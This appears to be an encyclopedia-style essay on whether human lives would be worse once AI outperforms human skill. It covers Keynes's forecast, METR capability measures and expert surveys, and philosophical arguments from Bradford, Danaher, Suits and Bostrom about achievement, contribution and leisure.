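# Human skill after AI surpasses it: the work and purposes that would remain

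## What it means for a human skill to become obsolete

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is the prospect that machines will do most of what people now do for a living, and do it better, so that human skill loses its practical use. English textile workers smashed machinery over a similar worry in the 1810s, and economists have argued since then about whether machines leave workers worse off. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, most of them physical or clerical, and people moved into work that called for judgement, language or invention. AI systems now do a good deal of that work too. This raises economic questions about jobs and income, and philosophical questions about whether people would live worse lives if nobody needed what they can do.

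### Outperformed, unpaid, unneeded

"Obsolete" can describe three situations that are easy to confuse. A skill is *outperformed* when a machine does the task better, *unpaid* when nobody pays a living wage for it, and *unneeded* when nothing depends on anyone having it. Any of these can be true without the others.

Mental arithmetic still has some use, although calculators outperform it and no employer hires people to do sums in their heads. A shopper who can estimate a total will notice a bill that is ten times too large, and an engineer with a feel for magnitudes will catch a misplaced decimal point.

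Power looms make cloth faster and more cheaply than hand weavers, and people no longer need hand-woven cloth to keep warm. Some hand weavers still earn a living. A 1993 Act of the British Parliament allows cloth to carry the name Harris Tweed only if islanders have woven it by hand at their homes in the Outer Hebrides, and buyers pay extra for that.

Running is obsolete in all three senses for nearly everyone who does it. Horses outran people long before cars did, and messengers no longer make their living on foot. Only a few athletes are paid to run, but millions of other people still do it. By contrast, a parent who settles a crying baby is unpaid but uses a skill that no machine matches and that a great deal depends on.

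The senses also come in degrees. A machine may do a job better but cost more than anyone will pay, and a worker who is worse than machines at everything may still find paid work through what economists call comparative advantage. Needing a skill is also different from needing a particular person. A hospital needs nurses, but it can usually replace any one of them within a few months. When people talk about "being needed", they often mean being needed as a particular person, which is more common in families than in workplaces.

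### Instrumental and final value

Philosophers distinguish two ways an activity can have value. It has *instrumental value* if it is a means to something else, as going to the dentist is a means to healthy teeth. It has *final value* if it is worth doing for its own sake, as most people would say of listening to music. Many writers call final value "intrinsic", but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that the word blurs two distinctions, because people can value a thing as an end even though its value depends on its relations to other things. A jumper may matter for its own sake partly because a grandmother knitted it.

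Most skilled activity has both instrumental and final value. Cooking feeds a household, and many cooks enjoy it. If a machine produces the same dinner, the instrumental value of cooking by hand falls, perhaps to nothing. The effect on its final value is less clear. It may be untouched, so that the cook has lost only a practical reason to cook. But some final value may depend on usefulness. People admire a lifeboat crew because somebody might drown. If nobody could drown, the crew's work would seem to lose some of its value, even if its members rowed just as well.

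The questions about jobs and purpose need separate answers. Whether people can sell their work for enough to live on depends on wages, prices, laws and who owns the machines. If they cannot, a government could in principle provide an income. But that income would not settle whether a life is worse when nobody relies on one's efforts. Keeping the job might not settle it either. If a state banned self-driving lorries, drivers would keep their wages, but they would know that the goods could have arrived without them.

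### Keynes's forecast and the record since

The best-known attempt to take both questions together is "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", an essay that the British economist John Maynard Keynes published in 1930, as the Great Depression was setting in. Keynes argued that, despite the slump, compounding investment and technical progress would make the advanced countries four to eight times richer within a century if there were no major wars or large population growth. Humanity would then have nearly solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. Along the way, societies would experience "technological unemployment" as they found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. Eventually people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and would want even that much mainly from ingrained habit.

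Keynes thought the leisure could bring harm as well as benefit. He believed people had evolved to strive and would have to shed the habits of countless generations within a few decades. He wondered whether a general "nervous breakdown" would follow, of the kind he saw among wives who had lost their traditional tasks because of their wealth. He was also discouraged by how the rich of his day used their freedom.

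The forecast of income has turned out about right for the richest countries, but the forecast of hours has not. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), called it "quite wrong", because few people work 15 hours a week and even Germans work 30 to 32. Retirement, however, has grown, because people live longer, stay healthy for longer and stop work earlier. A person who works 40 hours a week from the age of 22 to 62, and dies at 82, averages about 27 hours a week over those 60 years. That is well below a full working week but still far above 15 hours, and most of the free time comes in one block at the end.

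People did not take more of their new wealth as free time, and part of the standard explanation is that higher wages have two opposing effects. Richer people can afford more leisure, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. Cowen expects the second effect to dominate for some time with AI, because people who learn to use it early gain an edge over those who wait. The "leisure dividend" would then come late in life. This is a conjecture, since his evidence is largely his own diary and those of people close to the industry. Keynes himself noticed another possible reason, which is that although some needs are absolute, the desire to feel superior to other people may have no limit.

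The record since 1930 is a weak guide to a world in which machines could do nearly everything, because throughout that period employers still needed people and, over the long run, paid them more. It shows that wealth alone does not bring a fifteen-hour week, but it is little evidence of how people would live if the demand for their work went away.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance that the system succeeds is modelled as

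P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The quantity *h* is the "50% time horizon": the length of task, in human time, at which the system succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that public models were still gaining quickly in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities were becoming harder to measure.

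The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is better established than their level. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The same proportional increase can also be harder to achieve at some horizon lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

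AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and in mathematics, where it has proved conjectures that had been open for decades. It is weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

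These tests include no manual work. A model that can write a long program in an afternoon cannot, by itself, rewire an old house or bathe a patient. The law also reserves some roles for humans, such as jurors and members of parliament, however capable machines become.

### What people expect, and by when

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people differ by decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI specialists, "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public. To meet the survey's milestone, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must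 also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The forecasters predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance by 2039, an even chance by 2050 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that it happens, combining their two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

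The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress, at least in software. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one new model. But a fast year in programming does not show that every office occupation will change at the same speed.

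In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked its own staff and US adults when AI would be technically able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). For the hardest task, a Nobel-level discovery, 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be capable of it by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, thought that AI would by then be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current job. Anthropic's employees see the newest systems first, but they also work for a company whose prospects depend on those systems, and their answers are not the company's official forecast.

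A person could consistently expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone not to arrive until 2050, since making one great discovery is a much narrower feat than beating strong professionals in every office occupation at a tolerable price. Both milestones concern only whether AI outperforms people, not whether anyone would still pay for human work. Sacher and colleagues did find, however, that in both groups those who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment.

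### The main views

On one view, a good life requires solving hard problems for people who rely on you, so a world in which machines solve everything would be a loss even if everyone were rich. Others reply that people have always spent some of their best hours on games, crafts and company, and that activities chosen for their own sake are enough. Among those who focus on what abundance would bring, some expect free time, while Cowen expects the opposite for the foreseeable future, a "surfeit of meaning", because people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI. Some writers think the greater danger is political, because people whose work nobody needs lose the bargaining power that work gave them.

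These views differ partly over values, which no study will settle, and partly over facts. People disagree about whether human work would still earn a wage once machines could do all of it, and about how far people without paid work suffer from the lack of work itself rather than of money or standing. Chess players, Go players and now mathematicians have had to decide whether to carry on after machines overtook them, and their choices are evidence about whether a pursuit can survive being outperformed. People also disagree about whether those who rely on AI keep their skills and their wish to use them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Only 37 per cent of the public agreed, while 39 per cent expected people to get worse.

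## The view that a good life needs hard problems and being needed

This view appears as early as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the manager of a robot factory promises that machines will end poverty and free everyone from degrading labour. The company's engineer, Alquist, answers that there was "something good in service" and a kind of virtue in toil. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman discusses Alquist alongside the young Karl Marx, who thought that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need.

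AI has brought the view new defenders. Gregory Conti fears that AI will take away the kind of achievement by which people discover their talents and settle on a vocation, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In the same piece, a colleague of Conti's replies that machines will still leave things worth attempting. In *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI* (2024), the philosopher John Tasioulas suggests that the core value of work is achievement, meaning using human powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end.

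AI threatens both halves of that definition. It might leave people with nothing difficult to do, or with difficult things to do that serve no purpose. It might also leave them with plenty of difficult work that serves a purpose, but weaken their will to start it. Each possibility is the basis for a separate argument, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

### The argument from difficulty

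1. Achievement is one of the things that make a human life go well.
2. Something is an achievement for a person only if it is difficult for that person.
3. If machines can solve every problem better than people can, nothing worth doing will be difficult for people.

Therefore people in such a world will have no achievements, and their lives will be worse in that respect.

The main philosophical defence of the first two premises is Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). In a 2016 summary, also titled *Achievement*, Bradford explains that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, and the person must bring about the product competently, which roughly means knowing what they are doing. An acorn growing into an oak is therefore not an achievement, and neither is winning the lottery. But an achievement can involve some luck. The development of penicillin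 involved a good deal of it and was still to the developers' credit.

An achievement need not produce anything valuable. Standing on top of Mount Everest does nobody any good, yet the first ascent was a great achievement, and arriving by helicopter would not have been. Difficulty varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is easy for most adults but can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

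In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that difficulty is good by drawing on perfectionism, the theory that people flourish by exercising characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity, and competence depends on it. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise whenever they make an effort. A useful product makes an achievement better, but Bradford argues that even the achievement of curing cancer does not get all its value from the product.

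On this account, the third premise is false as stated. A car can cover ten kilometres in a few minutes, but running that distance takes as much effort as it did before cars existed. Difficulty depends on the task and the person, and a machine that does the same task changes neither. The runner loses the difficulty only by getting into the car. A stronger problem-solver therefore makes difficulty optional but doesn't abolish it.

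Optional difficulty can look pointless, though. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, hold that people cannot earn more credit by making a task arbitrarily harder. Bradford accepts that washing all one's clothes with a basin and washboard would be an achievement, but she explains that people have little reason to do it because more valuable achievements and more pressing duties compete for their time. She also notes that many people already bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better. Her explanation implies that if very capable machines took over the pressing duties, part of the reason against the washboard would disappear, and laborious hobbies would make more sense than they do now.

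Some philosophers think that this concedes too little to the pessimist. *All Play and No Work?*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics*, argues that AI would undermine the meaning and value of research and art even if people kept doing them. That could be true if their value depends partly on being useful, as the value of a lifeboat crew's work seems to. But then the loss would come from no longer being useful and would have little to do with difficulty.

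Only one explorer can be the first to reach the South Pole, and if machines make every discovery first, no human will be the first to discover anything again. Lederman, who grew up admiring polar explorers and scientists, initially thought this would be an irreparable loss. He changed his mind by imagining that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse for it, because he still saved a vast number of people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the joy of making it, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

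Lederman's example shows that being first matters little in itself, but it is less comforting than it looks, because the alien never told anyone on Earth and the sick still depended on Fleming. An AI that found penicillin first would hand it over. Fleming could then work just as hard, and understand just as much, without saving anybody. The example makes the value of his work depend on being useful rather than being first, and usefulness is what capable machines threaten most directly.

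Machines that seem to have achievements of their own also challenge Bradford's theory, which rests on characteristically human capacities. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, argues that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol meets Bradford's conditions for an achievement, and that the credit belongs to the AI itself. Human players lose nothing by this unless they were competing for a place at the top. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the problem facing those players, starting from Lee's decision to retire.

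### The argument from contribution

1. A life has more meaning if the person contributes something of worth to others.
2. A person contributes something only if others would be worse off without it.
3. If machines can supply everything that people need at least as well, nobody will be worse off without any person's efforts.

Therefore nobody in such a world will contribute anything, and their lives will have less meaning.

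In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses a mathematical model to study growth in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He ends by writing that work has given people a sense that others would miss them. If half the workforce stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

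Philosophers who defend the first premise often start from Susan Wolf's view that meaning arises where "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" (quoted in *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons*, 2012). On this view, contentedly sorting paper clips for forty years doesn't give a life meaning because the work isn't worthwhile, and saving lives as a surgeon doesn't either if the surgeon feels nothing for the work. Some philosophers deny that the activity has to be worthwhile. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* argues that activities without objective value need not be pointless, and that people's lives gain meaning as they become more fulfilled. If so, sorting paper clips might be enough, and AI would threaten meaning only by making people less fulfilled.

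Danaher and Nyholm apply Wolf's idea to paid work. For a job to be meaningful, they argue, both the workplace's overall output and the worker's own tasks must have value, and the worker must see that value. A trader who enjoys financing illegal arms deals fails this test, while a trader who does much the same tasks to fund health care in poor countries can pass it. One thing that makes work meaningful is achievement, which they assess by looking at four variables:

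- how valuable the output is;
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck;
- what the person put into it, in effort, time or attention;
- how voluntarily the person acted.

They then ask what automation does to each. If a machine replaces a worker completely, that worker's achievements in the job end. More often, a machine takes over some tasks and the worker has to collaborate with it. People who maintain machines resemble a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform. People who follow a machine's orders, such as warehouse staff on a route planned by an algorithm, lose the chance to use their judgement. Those who supervise machines do better, but even AlphaGo's programmers could not take credit for its particular moves. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that automation tends to lower the value of people's tasks, reduce what people put into them, and cut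 the causal link between people and valuable results. They call the resulting loss of credit an "achievement gap". They put little weight on voluntariness, because they think something done under pressure can still be an achievement.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that automation may create some opportunities for achievement while removing others, so Danaher and Nyholm would need to show that it removes more than it creates. Scripter also thinks that the warehouse worker's real complaint is a loss of autonomy. Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), rejects Danaher and Nyholm's view that achievement gaps are the reverse of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Tigard still agrees that workers may miss chances to achieve something. Scripter's objection is strong while people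 still do much of the paid work, but it weakens as machines take over entire occupations, because people who lose their jobs can no longer achieve anything through them.

Even then, it would not follow that people contribute nothing, because the second premise is too strong. Most people who work today could resign and their employers would find somebody else. When a nurse cleans a wound, the patient benefits from what the nurse did, even if a colleague would otherwise have done it, so it would be strange to say that the nurse contributed nothing.

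Defenders can repair the premise by applying it to groups. A hospital can replace any one nurse but would have to close if all of them left, so patients depend on the nurses as a group. Restrepo has this collective dependence in mind when he imagines half the workforce stopping work at once. AGI could end this dependence for all trades, whereas earlier machines ended it only for particular ones, such as hand weaving, and the displaced workers or their children could join others.

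This is a better argument, but it still needs an explanation of why a machine on standby should matter more than a colleague on standby. It probably matters more because the machine would do the job better. A patient who gets one competent nurse instead of another loses nothing. But a patient who gets a nurse instead of a machine that causes fewer infections and has a gentler touch is worse off, unless the patient values having a human there. So people can still contribute when someone else could take their place, but it is much harder when their help makes the result worse.

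In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) distinguish several ways in which work supports self-esteem. Sherlock Holmes takes pride in using his powers of deduction, whereas a doctor may take pride in the patients who recover. The doctor's pride is more fragile because it depends on a benefit outside the work itself, which someone else might come to provide. Cordasco and Véliz argue that governments could not protect this pride by keeping AI out of people's jobs, because workers would know that only the policy preserved their roles.

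The third premise also goes further than Restrepo's model supports. People in his AGI economy still have some economic use, since whatever they do frees computing power for something else, but he claims that their skill would no longer raise living standards appreciably. The model also leaves out friendship and family life. People miss a dead friend who never produced anything for them, and a child who wants a parent at bedtime may not accept a more patient substitute. Lederman considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might one day leave child-rearing to machines that do it better. Lederman doubts that this holds for small acts of care, where the value of helping one another may outweigh the disadvantage of doing it less well.

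Wolf's account leaves open whether a good life requires being needed, because people can love and engage with something that does not need them, as most readers of history do. The argument is easier to make on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory. As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and people could not produce value if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough.

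### The argument from motivation

A person might accept that hard tasks will always be available and still doubt that many people will take them up.

1. People acquire demanding skills and deep understanding only through long effort.
2. Most people make that effort because they want a result that they cannot get more easily.
3. AI will give them the result for the asking.

Therefore most people will stop making the effort, and will lack the abilities that achievement requires.

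Nyholm, who teaches the ethics of AI in Munich, told Big Think that many of his students no longer bother with demanding texts when they can get an AI summary in seconds. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* describes the incentive behind this. A student who toils over every sentence of an essay has less reason to do so again if a classmate gets an equally good one from AI. In *Work Quake*, a collection of essays by Hutson, Downes and colleagues, Thomas Laudal extends the worry to society as a whole, predicting that people will give up if they let AI substitute for them everywhere. In the same collection, Stephen Downes predicts instead that people will take to their new capabilities "like fish to water", and suggests that much of the anxiety comes from professionals who stand to lose status.

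The premise about why people make an effort is the doubtful one. People train for marathons even though they have easier ways to travel 42 kilometres. The evidence from students is also ambiguous, since a student who uses AI to pass a course may have wanted only the grade. Such a student may have no worse motives than earlier students, who had to read the book to get the same grade.

Part of the argument still holds. Adults who take up hard hobbies often choose things they already enjoy or expect to enjoy, but many skills become rewarding only after years of practice. A child who has played the violin for three months has worked hard and still sounds terrible. Until the skill becomes rewarding, learners may need exams, parents or the prospect of a job to keep them going. AI could weaken those supports without changing anyone's capacity to enjoy the skill eventually. *All Play and No Work?*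 similarly warns that weaker incentives could lead to a great deskilling of humanity. Measuring how far this happens would take experiments on learners rather than philosophical argument.

Another version of this argument does not depend on predicting behaviour. Scripter reports Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther's view that full automation would create "striving gaps", in which people could no longer rationally intend to bring about valuable results through work. A person can sensibly dig a well by hand for exercise, but not to supply a village that already has running water. This seems right, but it rules out only striving for the result. A person could still strive to gain the skill or to understand the problem.

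### A researcher whose cure an AI could find overnight

Suppose a biochemist has spent twelve years looking for a cure for a fatal childhood disease. A new AI system could find one overnight, and other machines can test, make and deliver the drug.

The problem is as difficult for her as it was the day before. If she ignored the AI and found the cure herself five years later, that would be an achievement on Bradford's account. Her twelve years of work also keep their value, since Bradford has argued that a difficult, competent effort can count as an achievement even if it misses its goal.

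But she cannot decently ignore the AI, because children would die while she worked. The comparison with running fails here, because a runner can ignore cars only when nobody needs him to arrive sooner. If he were carrying medicine to a sick town, he ought to take a lift. The patients would need her research only as long as everyone declined to ask the AI for a cure, and nobody has the right to decline on their behalf. So she asks, and the children get their cure. They no longer need her as a researcher, and she cannot change that by working harder.

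The biochemist can still learn why the drug works, even though the AI found out first. That might take months of hard study, and her training would let her follow an explanation that few other people could. Lederman agrees that some truths are good to understand for their own sake, but his examples are mathematics and the nature of our existence. He suspects that the workings of penicillin matter mainly for what they allowed people to do. She may therefore have less left to value than a mathematician would in her position, and she would have even less if the explanation were too complicated for any human to follow. Lederman shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

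She still has good reason to carry on if she loves biochemistry, but if she entered the field because her brother died of the disease, she has what she wanted and must find something else to do. An eighteen-year-old deciding whether to begin the same training has lost one of the strongest reasons for it.

It need not be selfish of her to mind, because she can be glad of the cure and still have lost something. Lederman thinks that grief of this kind is reasonable. He compares the loss to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where villagers once had separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation. People there may mourn the words, but he does not hear them asking for the days when they could not be sure of a meal. He also asks what "stranger narcissism" there could be than lamenting the end of disease because it takes away someone's chance to be a hero,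 which is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have the disease back.

### What the view has to show

The biochemist's case supports the claim that people would lose a real good if nobody needed their work. The view that a good life needs this good is stronger, so its defenders must also show that nothing else could make up for the loss. Lederman thinks that love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom, who is similarly hopeful, doesn't explain how to weigh different sources of value against one another. But pessimists need to explain this just as much.

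Defenders of this view must also explain why many retired people live well although no employer or patient depends on them. A view that implies their lives are bad must be wrong. A defender could say that retired people look back on what they contributed earlier, or that their families still rely on them. The first answer would not apply to a generation that had never worked. The second suggests that being needed at home may be enough.

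Finally, defenders must show that the loss would outlast the people who grew up expecting to work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that people build their identities around particular occupations over many years. A laid-off engineer of fifty may have no real access to other sources of meaning, even if many exist. This is a strong reason to worry about the transition, but it does not apply to a child born afterwards, who would build an identity around something else. To show that the child would also lose something, defenders would have to explain why it is worse to spend a life on challenges one chooses for oneself than on problems other people need solved.

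## The view that activity chosen for its own sake is enough

Some philosophers argue that life need not be worse after AI surpasses human skill. They think a good life needs *autotelic* activity, meaning activity done for its own sake, but does not need anyone to depend on the result. People grow food, build houses and cure diseases partly so that they and others will be free to play music, climb hills and sit up late with friends, and it would be odd if those activities lost their value once everybody had time for them.

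The classic statement of this view is *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), a comic dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits that begins where Aesop's fable ends. In the fable, a grasshopper sings all summer, begs the ants for food in winter and goes hungry. Suits's Grasshopper starves too, but his only regret is having asked the ants for help. He tells his disciples that technology may one day abolish winters, and that his idle life is what justifies anybody's work.

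### What counts as a game

Most of the book is about how to define a game. Kontos (1981), in *Homo Ludens*, sets out the definition, which has four parts. Golf illustrates them:

- The *prelusory goal* (from *ludus*, Latin for game) is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the more efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
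- The *lusory means* are the ways that the rules still allow, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". According to a passage from the book quoted in The Marginalian (2026), people think it irrational to do this anywhere else, but it is essential in games.

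The player's attitude matters as much as the rules. Someone who has set herself to cross a city on foot is playing a game, but someone who walks the same route because she can't afford the bus is not. Suits's own example is Edmund Hillary, who used the best methods he had for climbing Everest but would have refused a helicopter, because he wanted to climb the mountain and not merely to be at the top. A game in this sense can be exhausting, solemn and dangerous.

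Mitchell observes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games seldom cite more than Suits's short definition. Suits had a larger purpose for it. He wanted to work out what people would do if there was nothing left they had to do.

### Suits's Utopia and his doubt about it

In the Utopia that the Grasshopper imagines, people control machines by telepathy, and the machines do all the work without a maintenance crew. Everyone can have yachts and diamonds, and nobody has any trouble with other people. One of the disciples, Skepticus, notices that nobody governs or does science, since there is nothing to put right or find out. Even art, love and friendship seem to have gone, and playing games looks like the only occupation left.

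Skepticus objects that scientists value the search at least as much as the knowledge, and that the same could be true of any kind of work. The Grasshopper agrees, and lets people in Utopia work if they want to. He imagines a man who is bored after ten years of travelling and lying in the sun, and takes up carpentry. The machines provide houses instantly, so he builds only because he likes building. Another bored man takes up science. The computers already hold the answer to his problem, but he doesn't look it up, just as people do a crossword without waiting for the newspaper to print the solution the next day.

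The Grasshopper concludes that both men are playing games, because both have chosen obstacles they could have avoided. A lumberjack may swing the same axe to supply a sawmill and to compete at a woodcutters' picnic, and in Utopia every trade would be like the competition. Once people strive again, they can win, lose and admire one another, so they regain friendship and have something to make art about.

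The carpenter fits the definition better than the scientist. Refusing to look up the answer is an unnecessary obstacle if the scientist only wants to have it, but if he wants to understand it, looking it up may save him little effort, because he would still have to think it through. People reading a novel or talking to a friend aren't choosing a less efficient way to reach a goal either. Suits's own characters treat games as only one kind of leisure, and Kontos complains that Suits moves from idleness to game playing without an argument. Suits shows that people could still make an effort when they no longer needed to, but he doesn't show that all such effort would be a game, and people who defend autotelic activity have no reason to claim that it would.

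Skepticus also mentions Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. The Grasshopper replies that Alexander could have given everything back and started again, as chess players reset the pieces. Kontos finds this absurd, because a second conquest would be an anticlimax and Hillary's climb of Everest had meaning only the first time. That may be true for Hillary, but thousands of people have climbed Everest since, and few of them seem to have thought that his climb made theirs pointless.

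Suits himself had a more serious doubt. Skepticus says that not everyone likes games and that people want their activities to have a purpose. This gives the Grasshopper a vision of Utopia's collapse, in which its citizens decide that lives spent merely on games are scarcely worth living and turn their pastimes back into tasks on which human survival depends. He now understands his recurring dream, in which he persuades people that their ordinary work is really a game and each person vanishes once persuaded. He concludes that most people will not find life worth living unless they can believe they are doing something useful.

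This is a prediction about what people need to believe, and a false belief would meet that need just as well, so it is weaker than the claim that a useless life is a bad one. Kontos also gives reasons to doubt the prediction. Suits changes the machines completely but leaves people as they were, still craving what they learned to crave under scarcity. He also removes most human company along with its problems, and gives people solitary things to do. People who sing in choirs or play on football teams might take longer to despair than a carpenter working alone.

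Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, goes further and holds that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the company at work but find the tasks tedious, and Chapman thinks a much improved village life could give them that company without the tedious tasks. If Chapman is right, Suits was wrong about "most people", though he may have been right about surgeons, scientists and many writers on the subject.

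### Danaher's choice between cyborgs and games

Suits left open how a society might get to Utopia and whether it should want to. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that it should. He thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who believe they enjoy it, and that societies should hasten the day when employers no longer need humans.

Automation outside work worries him more. He lists five threats to human flourishing:

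- Machines block human achievement, an argument that he and Nyholm later developed into the idea of an achievement gap.
- They make the world harder to understand and so encourage a new kind of superstition.
- They distract people and monopolise their attention.
- They manipulate and dominate people, who lose autonomy.
- They turn people into passive recipients of benefits who no longer bring about change.

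Danaher considers two responses. In a "Cyborg Utopia", people fuse themselves with machines to keep up with them. In a "Virtual Utopia", they stop trying to remain relevant to practical affairs and spend their time on games and in virtual worlds. He takes the cyborg option seriously, but believes its practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it first seems. According to *Automation and Utopia*, a review in the science fiction journal Vector, he also fears that it would prolong the system of paid work and make a universal basic income less likely. This fear is reasonable, because if implants made workers competitive again, employers would have a reason to demand them, and people who refused would struggle to find jobs.

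Danaher knows that retreating to virtual worlds sounds like giving up. Part of his defence is that people draw the line between real and virtual in the wrong place, since much of what they call real is virtual and vice versa. A chess title, for example, exists only because people agree to recognise it, and two people who become friends in an online game have a real friendship. Danaher also expects future games and virtual realities to be more absorbing than any so far.

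Games would answer his worry about achievement, since a game can be as difficult as its players like. They would also let people act and not just receive. They would do much less to prevent distraction and manipulation. If machines run the virtual worlds, they will control every detail of the surroundings in which players spend their days. Games companies already design their products to hold people's attention. In Danaher's utopia, players would need to be able to inspect the rules, change them and leave.

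### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

Nick Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how advanced AI could go disastrously wrong. *Deep Utopia* (2024), written as a week of fictional lectures, considers the opposite case. Bostrom assumes that people have kept AI safe and settled their political quarrels, and he asks what they would do then. These extreme assumptions serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator", a phrase Hammerton quotes from the book. They remove every practical reason for doing something so that one can see what other reasons are left.

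Bostrom arranges possible utopias as a ladder:

1. In a utopia of better government and culture, people still have problems such as scarcity and disease, but they handle them more fairly.
2. In a post-scarcity utopia, everyone has plenty.
3. In a post-work utopia, machines also do all the jobs.
4. In a post-instrumental utopia, people have no practical need to make an effort even in private life.
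5. In a "plastic" utopia, human nature is fully malleable. As Arena Magazine's *a solved world* describes it, people can alter their bodies, emotions and desires with a thought or a pill.

Most utopian writing stops at the lower rungs. A medieval peasant who dreamed of endless feasting was imagining abundance, but Bostrom points out that people with full fridges no longer consider that a utopia. Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. He would be free of those chores only on the fourth rung.

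Even the richest people would have some unmet wants. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both, as Bostrom explained in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. But their rivalry wouldn't give them a reason to get a job, because machines would build yachts better than they could and nobody would pay for their labour.

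### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom uses the term *shallow redundancy* for a world that doesn't need human jobs. People there still have practical reasons to do things, such as exercising to stay fit or tidying the house. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem and proposes to solve it with a leisure culture, in which schools and customs would prepare people to converse, play sport, make art and enjoy nature rather than for jobs. Hammerton found this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because it includes historical precedents.

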